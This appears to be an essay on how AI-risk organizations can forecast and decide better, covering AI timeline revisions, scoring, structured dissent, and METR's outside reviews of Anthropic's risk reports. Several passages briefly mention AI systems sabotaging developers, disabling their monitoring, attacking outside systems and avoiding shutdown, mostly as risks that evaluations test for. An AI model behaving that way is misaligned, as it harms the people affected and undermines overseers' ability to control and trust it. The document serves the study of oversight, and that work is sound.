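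Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic about AI progress. What they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

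Todd's list isn't a random sample, and its items aren't independent. Mathematics, coding and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so one surprise can make a dozen forecasts wrong at once. Faster progress also doesn't confirm everything that people worried about AI expect. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

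### How AI 2027's forecasters changed their minds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027 and what might follow. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. For example, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029 thinks 2027 is the most likely year, but their median is the end of 2029. Many readers, however, took the scenario as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Several newspapers later compared the earlier most likely year, 2027, with a new median and reported a longer delay than the team had announced.

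*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's unusually frank history of its team's forecasts. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. Five revisions in the same direction suggest that he was underreacting to the evidence, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. He started with such a late date partly because of a rule of thumb that people in AI safety are selected for expecting AGI soon. The selection was probably real, but in hindsight he seems to have discounted their views too heavily. He attributes his 2024 move to 2035 partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, and he may have been learning from them or conforming to them.

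Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo then moved their forecasts back toward later dates. By January 2026 Lifland's median was 2035, and Kokotajlo's had gone from 2027 to the end of 2030 in about a year. A group that warns of imminent AGI gains nothing by predicting it will come later, so these changes are good evidence that the two were responding to something other than their interests.

Some of the postponement followed criticism of the model behind the scenario. The model extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI could complete. In one version, which received about 40% of the weight, the length doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal, pointed out that this curve reaches infinity in under four years however short the tasks are at the start, because the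 doubling times (4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on) add up to only 45 months. When a reader replaced the starting length of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026.

Titotal argued that the team had almost no evidence for this particular curve. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms but not with the overall verdict, and that July he postponed his median by two years, partly because of corrections to the model. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's forecasts, had dissented from the start. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* argued that real-world experiments would slow AI research and that the scenario's developments would come much later.

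The team has also graded the scenario. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method, since grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied heavily on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speedup of software research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the forecast.

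By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By then the team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, at least one of which had been too fast, so part of the rise may come from the change of questions. They also counted failures, including a section in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. These results don't vindicate the curve that titotal criticized, since many other curves would also have predicted rapid progress. Nor does grading a scenario's pace test calibration, because a scenario describes a single path and gives no probabilities.

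The team's model does give probabilities, and in November 2026 one of its forecasts missed badly. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

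The surprise rests on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the same reasoning gives a factor of only about 1.2. The team also concluded that a pause had become extremely urgent, so this revision, unlike those of 2025, suits the policy they favour. They publish their forecasts every few months, so readers can see whether they reverse this revision if 2027 goes more slowly.

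### How a good score can mislead

An organization can get a good score by asking itself easy questions. If the campaign group added 12 predictions it was 99% sure of, such as that a certain company will still exist next year, and all came true, its Brier score would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. Comparing its score with the outsiders' score on the same questions would reveal this, because the outsiders would get the easy ones right too.

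An average score can also hide bias where it matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts on four public platforms matched outcomes fairly well overall but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An AI company may be well calibrated about release dates but overconfident about safeguards, so it should score the two separately and needs enough questions about each.

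A forecaster's good scores on benchmark questions are little help in judging their extinction estimates. Questions chosen because they bear on the danger should help more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and worried experts worked together, partly to find such questions.

Publishing scores may encourage people to avoid uncertain questions. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on the questions someone answers, but it doesn't reward them for answering hard ones. A calibrated forecaster expects to score 0.05 on a question where she is 95% sure and 0.24 where she is 60% sure, so she can improve her average by skipping uncertain questions, which are often the ones her organization most needs to think about. It's unclear how often this happens, but an employer can make it harder by having an outsider choose the questions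 and requiring everyone to answer all of them. It can also keep individual results private. Open Philanthropy published its overall score and gave each grant investigator a personal dashboard showing where they were over- or underconfident.

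## Organized dissent, published reasoning and outside review

Forecasts can only be scored after the event, which is often too late for the decisions that depended on them. To catch mistakes earlier, an organization has to show its reasoning to people who might disagree, such as doubtful colleagues, opponents or outside reviewers, and let them influence its conclusions or decisions.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

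The easiest way to get an opposing argument is to assign someone to make it. A devil's advocate argues against a plan regardless of her own view, so that the group doesn't settle too early on the option everyone likes. The exercise takes about an hour, and nobody has to risk their standing.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that the experimenters had written but attributed to three other people. Two of the three always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third sometimes argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had supposedly asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, but the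 devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured how many solutions people produced and how good they were. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to reject the assigned position, and one known to hold it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So a director whose analyst really thinks AI risk is 2% shouldn't introduce her as a devil's advocate, because colleagues may then treat her opinion as an exercise.

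People have good reason to react differently to sincere dissent and role-played dissent. Suppose an analyst who has read the same files as everyone else is twice as likely to think the risk is low when it is low as when it is high. Her sincere dissent should then lower a colleague's confidence that the risk is high from 50% to 33%, even before the colleague considers her arguments. If she is playing a role, the colleague should make no such adjustment and should judge only her arguments.

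These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, so they don't show that sincere dissent makes probability estimates more accurate. Disagreement doesn't always help, either. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups whose members each held different pieces of the relevant information gained nothing from starting with conflicting opinions.

Staged dissent may still be useful when nobody disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate stated better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but they took longer to finish. However, the study compared two kinds of staged dissent, and an organization with no doubters of its own could instead pay an outside sceptic who sincerely disagrees with its position.

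### Anonymous estimates before the meeting

A doubter may keep quiet because she thinks she is the only one. An organization can check whether she is by asking everyone for an anonymous risk estimate before a discussion, so that nobody can adjust their number to match the director's. It should specify the outcome and the date, and also ask each person to guess the group's median. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If staff at a pause group give a median of 12% but guess that their colleagues' median is 25%, they are deferring to a higher estimate than the group actually holds.

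The survey takes an hour of each person's time. It can fail if the people with the most unusual opinions don't answer. Suppose the members of a 15-person group estimate the risk at 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80%. If the three least worried people don't answer, the median rises only from 20% to 22.5%, but the lowest answer rises from 2% to 8%, and the group never learns that three of its members put the risk at 5% or less. In a group this small, colleagues may also guess who gave the outlying answers, so someone outside the group should collect the answers and remove identifying details.

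The blog post *Conviction by Proxy* argues that a group wouldn't dismiss an anonymous doubt the way it dismisses a devil's advocate, because someone submitted the doubt sincerely, but it acknowledges that this is an assumption. Anonymous doubters also can't answer questions, so an objection that depends on detailed knowledge usually needs a named author.

An organization should set up protections for employees who object by name before it has bad news to argue about. For example, any employee could submit one signed objection a quarter, the decision maker would have to answer it in writing within two weeks, and the board would receive both documents unedited. The quarterly limit keeps one determined person from taking up all of management's time. The procedure can still fail without anyone noticing if managers answer every objection but stop giving the objectors interesting work. Employees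 who left OpenAI reportedly felt sidelined more often than they were fired, so a board should compare objectors' later promotions and assignments with those of similar colleagues. There is little direct evidence that such procedures improve decisions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and settle in advance what would count as evidence. This is meant to stop them from arguing with a weak version of the other side's case, or deciding what a result means only after seeing it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

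They recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and 11 worried participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

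For eight weeks the participants debated online and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In each call they had to summarize the other person's position and then look for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of them into ten-minute forecasts and chose four for longer study.

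| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

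Participants' opinions barely changed, and some of the change was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI that spring. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

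One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the researchers calculated that the answer would bring them only about 1.2 points closer on average. It is hard to find a question that would do more, because one of its answers may widen the gap. Suppose a worried person at 25% thinks the discovery has a 50% chance, and would move to 40% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The discovery would widen their gap from 24 points to 34.5, and its absence would narrow the gap to 9.5. If the true chance of the discovery is 30%, halfway between their estimates, the gap will average 17 points.

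If the two sides had agreed on the chance of the discovery, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate is already the average of her possible future ones. A near-term question therefore narrows the expected gap between opponents only if they disagree about the near term, or if the answer might make the sceptic the more worried of the two. These participants disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030.

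The worried group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. A safety nonprofit could therefore spend a year on its own biggest uncertainty and not persuade its critics. Both groups also found it informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers thought this was probably because a respected colleague's change of mind would mean that new evidence had appeared. But relying on peers in this way would also let everyone in a group wait for someone else to change first.

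The choice of participants made large changes of opinion unlikely. The sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% through months of argument in the tournament, and the organizers wanted worried participants who could present their own side clearly. Ordinary staff at a campaign group or a lab might move more. The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project, so the study tested the worried group's openness less thoroughly. Still, it found common ground that a debate about p(doom) would have missed. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

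Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields tend to like it. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and thought the results were better. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look more pleasant than it is. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing psychologists, which might eventually reduce the work.

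### Publishing the argument and the mistakes

Open Philanthropy created its worldview investigations team to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI. Carlsmith, who joined in 2019 and later led the team, recalls four hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted any thoughtful person, even one with no trust in Open Philanthropy's staff, to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake. It knew most readers would never do this, but expected that the possibility would keep the staff honest.

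One of the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk was that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. He gave this a 40% chance. A reader who thinks 80% is right can double the final estimate from about 5% to 10%, and knows exactly which step they disagree with. Even a few checks are useful. If ten readers each examine a random twentieth of a report, any given error has a 40% chance of being in a part that at least one of them examines.

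The team wrote book-length reports over many years, which few organizations have the resources to do. Publication also does not correct some biases. A funder that already suspects AI is important chooses the questions and hires the writers, and readers who check each step may not think of a different way to structure the estimate.

A prize can pay people to argue against an organization's position when they would otherwise have no reason to. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winner argued that AI would be less than 1% likely to deceive its developers by default. The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, which suggests they weren't just rewarding agreement. But it is hard to trace any change in Open Philanthropy's grants to the contest.

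GiveWell has a clearer example of criticism changing a decision. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell's model assumed the income gains from treating children for parasitic worms would not fade over time. GiveWell agreed and estimated that allowing for fading would make the treatment 10 to 30% less cost-effective. It paid the critics $20,000 and opened a contest to find more errors. The criticism was useful because it changed a number that directly affected grants. An AI organization could invite the same kind of criticism by publishing the assumptions behind its policy, such as the fraction of risk a pause would remove.

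GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes, including one from its first year, when its founders promoted it online without disclosing who they were. A list like this takes little time to maintain and makes it easier for staff to admit the next error. It can turn into advertising, though, if it contains only small or old mistakes. Readers can check whether it includes errors that outsiders found, and whether each entry names a decision that changed.

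AI companies more often concede mistakes when a critic presses them. In October 2026 Amodei replied at length to nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters better. One concerned a letter to Congress, since retracted, in which Anthropic blamed Claude's attacks on outside systems on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Amodei called four others ordinary business and said the remaining two, both changes to safety policies, were needed for flexibility. His reply was unusually direct, but Congress had already read the letter. An outside reader might have caught the problem before it was sent.

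### Reviewers inside Anthropic

Published reasoning can't include everything a lab knows, because some of it would help competitors or people planning attacks. But a lab can let outsiders review the confidential material and publish their conclusions. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude was only an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement. METR had no right to disclose its findings, and nobody formally expected them to affect a release.

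By 2026 METR was publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, which the company sets out as chains of claims. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer can accept the conclusion and still reject the reasoning behind one of the claims.

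METR did roughly this in March, when it reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment tests, meaning how reliably they would catch a misaligned model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned before testing, and it passes every test, as an aligned model always would. If the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, the chance falls to 0.5%. If they catch half, it falls only to 2.6%. Anthropic's confidence therefore depends on the tests' sensitivity, which the test results can't establish.

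In November METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI will automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report also listed an updated threshold for automated research among its recent policy changes. The update may have been sensible, but a company that revises a threshold can let readers judge the change by reporting results under both the old and new versions.

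METR's access and publication rights differed between the reviews it did that autumn.

| Subject of review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
| Misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it | No redactions, minor changes to wording and method |
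| Speed of AI research (November) | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the second from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The third comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In November METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions made the review with the deepest access the hardest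 for readers to check, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment and therefore on its independence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The ties are a weakness, because a reviewer's friendships may affect which doubts seem worth pressing. But METR also publicly suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning sign, which a captured reviewer would probably have avoided doing.

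METR's follow-up questions in an earlier review also helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about whether training methods could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed the original and updated versions of two Anthropic reports, and METR (2026) included an appendix on how its sabotage review had changed between versions. Publishing both versions lets readers see what changed, though they can't always tell who persuaded whom.

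Since October, a METR team has had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Six people is about one reviewer for every 800 employees. Working alongside Anthropic's staff may also make the reviewers think more like them over time, so METR could rotate the reviewers and keep some analysts outside the company.

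Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors can have their own stake in a lab, so it matters who METR's donors are. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that Anthropic conceded pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one contract, but it could still be biased. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment leaned toward an imaginary client even though they had nothing to gain.

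The company also still chooses who reviews it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests other than the shareholders', can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. A reviewer picked by the Trust would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Reviewing several companies at once also helps, because the reviewer can compare them and can continue with the others after losing access to one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

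### Separating the estimate from the campaign

An organization can also assign its risk estimate to people who don't have to defend its policy. In a pause group, two analysts could write the estimate without drafting leaflets or speaking to journalists, which would spare them the one-sided preparation that biased the debaters. They would still know which answer their employer wanted, so separation should reduce the bias without removing it. Separation also makes campaigners lose touch with the evidence, and the analysts may drift toward questions nobody needs answered.

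Separation fails if the director publishes only the estimates that help the campaign. A fixed publication date prevents this, because people who expect an estimate each January are likely to ask why one is late or missing.

The group should also write down in advance what would change its policy, because after a surprising result people can usually find a reason why it doesn't count. A pause group whose threshold is 2% might adopt this rule: "If our estimate of the risk without a pause is below 4% in two consecutive surveys, members will vote within three months on whether to keep the demand." Requiring two surveys protects the policy from one odd result. A second rule should cover effectiveness, for example by requiring a vote if no second country has joined an agreement by the end of 2028. Staff could avoid triggering the first rule by raising their own estimates, so the survey should include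 a few outsiders whose numbers the group reports separately.

Anthropic's dropped pledge showed that written rules can fail if the evidence is ambiguous or the organization rewrites them. A rule that triggers a vote or a published explanation is easier to keep than one that triggers a shutdown, though it constrains the organization less.

### A plan for a 15-person pause group

In the plans below, "tested" means an experiment found that the step, or something close to it, improved people's judgment, though not in an organization that works on AI. "Plausible" steps have indirect evidence, and "untested" steps have only a good argument. The hours are rough guesses for the whole staff over a year.

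| Step | Hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before each of four major decisions, everyone lists the weaknesses in the group's own case | 30 | Tested |
| Staff take a short course in probability, then forecast each quarter on questions an outsider picks | 180 | Tested |
| Everyone gives an anonymous risk estimate twice a year, before the strategy meeting | 30 | Plausible |
| A sincere doubter, or a paid outsider, writes the case against the plan and the director replies in writing | 90 | Plausible |
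| Strangers read each major message and explain what they learned from it | 24 | Plausible |
| Two people who don't campaign publish the risk estimate every January | 120 | Untested |
| The group writes down what would trigger a vote on its policy | 30 | Untested |
| It publishes its mistakes and what changed because of each | 20 | Untested |

The total is 524 hours, about 2% of the working time of 15 people who each work 1,700 hours a year. A group that can spare only 60 hours should keep the list of weaknesses and the anonymous estimates.

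The steps work best in order. Suppose the January survey has a median of 20% and a lowest answer of 2%. The outsider who collected the answers offers the person who gave 2% two paid weeks to write a memo making their case, anonymously if they prefer. In the memo, they argue that a pause would mostly move development abroad. The director replies that inspections could prevent this, and the two agree to forecast whether inspectors in a trial will find a hidden training run, which would help settle the question. The group can now score the disagreement, and if the inspectors fail, the dissenter won't have to restart the argument from scratch.

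### A plan for a lab's safety team

A safety team has better data than a pause group, but its employer loses money when the team finds a problem. The team's plan therefore focuses on the days before a release.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysts grade test results before learning which model produced them or what score it needs | Tested |
| Before testing, the team gives an outside reviewer a list of results that would delay the release | Plausible |
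| Everyone who worked on the tests gives an anonymous probability of a serious incident before the release meeting | Plausible |
| Once a year, the team designs a disputed test together with outside critics | Plausible |
| Signed objections go unedited to the board, which tracks what happens to the objectors' careers | Untested |
| A body other than management picks an outside reviewer for a fixed term, paid from a pooled fund | Untested |
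| The reviewer may publish its conclusions and say which of them rest on redacted evidence | Untested |

In the lawsuit experiment, students who learned their side only after reading the file made less biased predictions, which is the evidence for the first step. Safety analysts may recognize a model from its style, so masking its name will work only some of the time. Paying the testers in cash would fit the plan too, but it can't replace the other steps.

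The list of results should include how often the team may repeat a test. Suppose the team will delay a release if a model disables its monitoring more than twice in 1,000 runs. A model that does so three times per 1,000 runs on average will pass by luck 42% of the time. If the team repeats a failed test up to twice, perhaps to rule out a bug, and accepts any pass, the same model will pass 81% of the time. The team could instead commit to running three tests whatever the first one shows, and count all 3,000 runs.

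A lab could find out fairly quickly whether its analysts grade results better when they don't know which model produced them. It tests many versions of its models each year, so it could hide the model's identity in a random half of the results and have an outside reviewer grade all of them. If the analysts are more lenient than the reviewer only when they know which model they are grading, the lab should hide the model's identity in the other half too.
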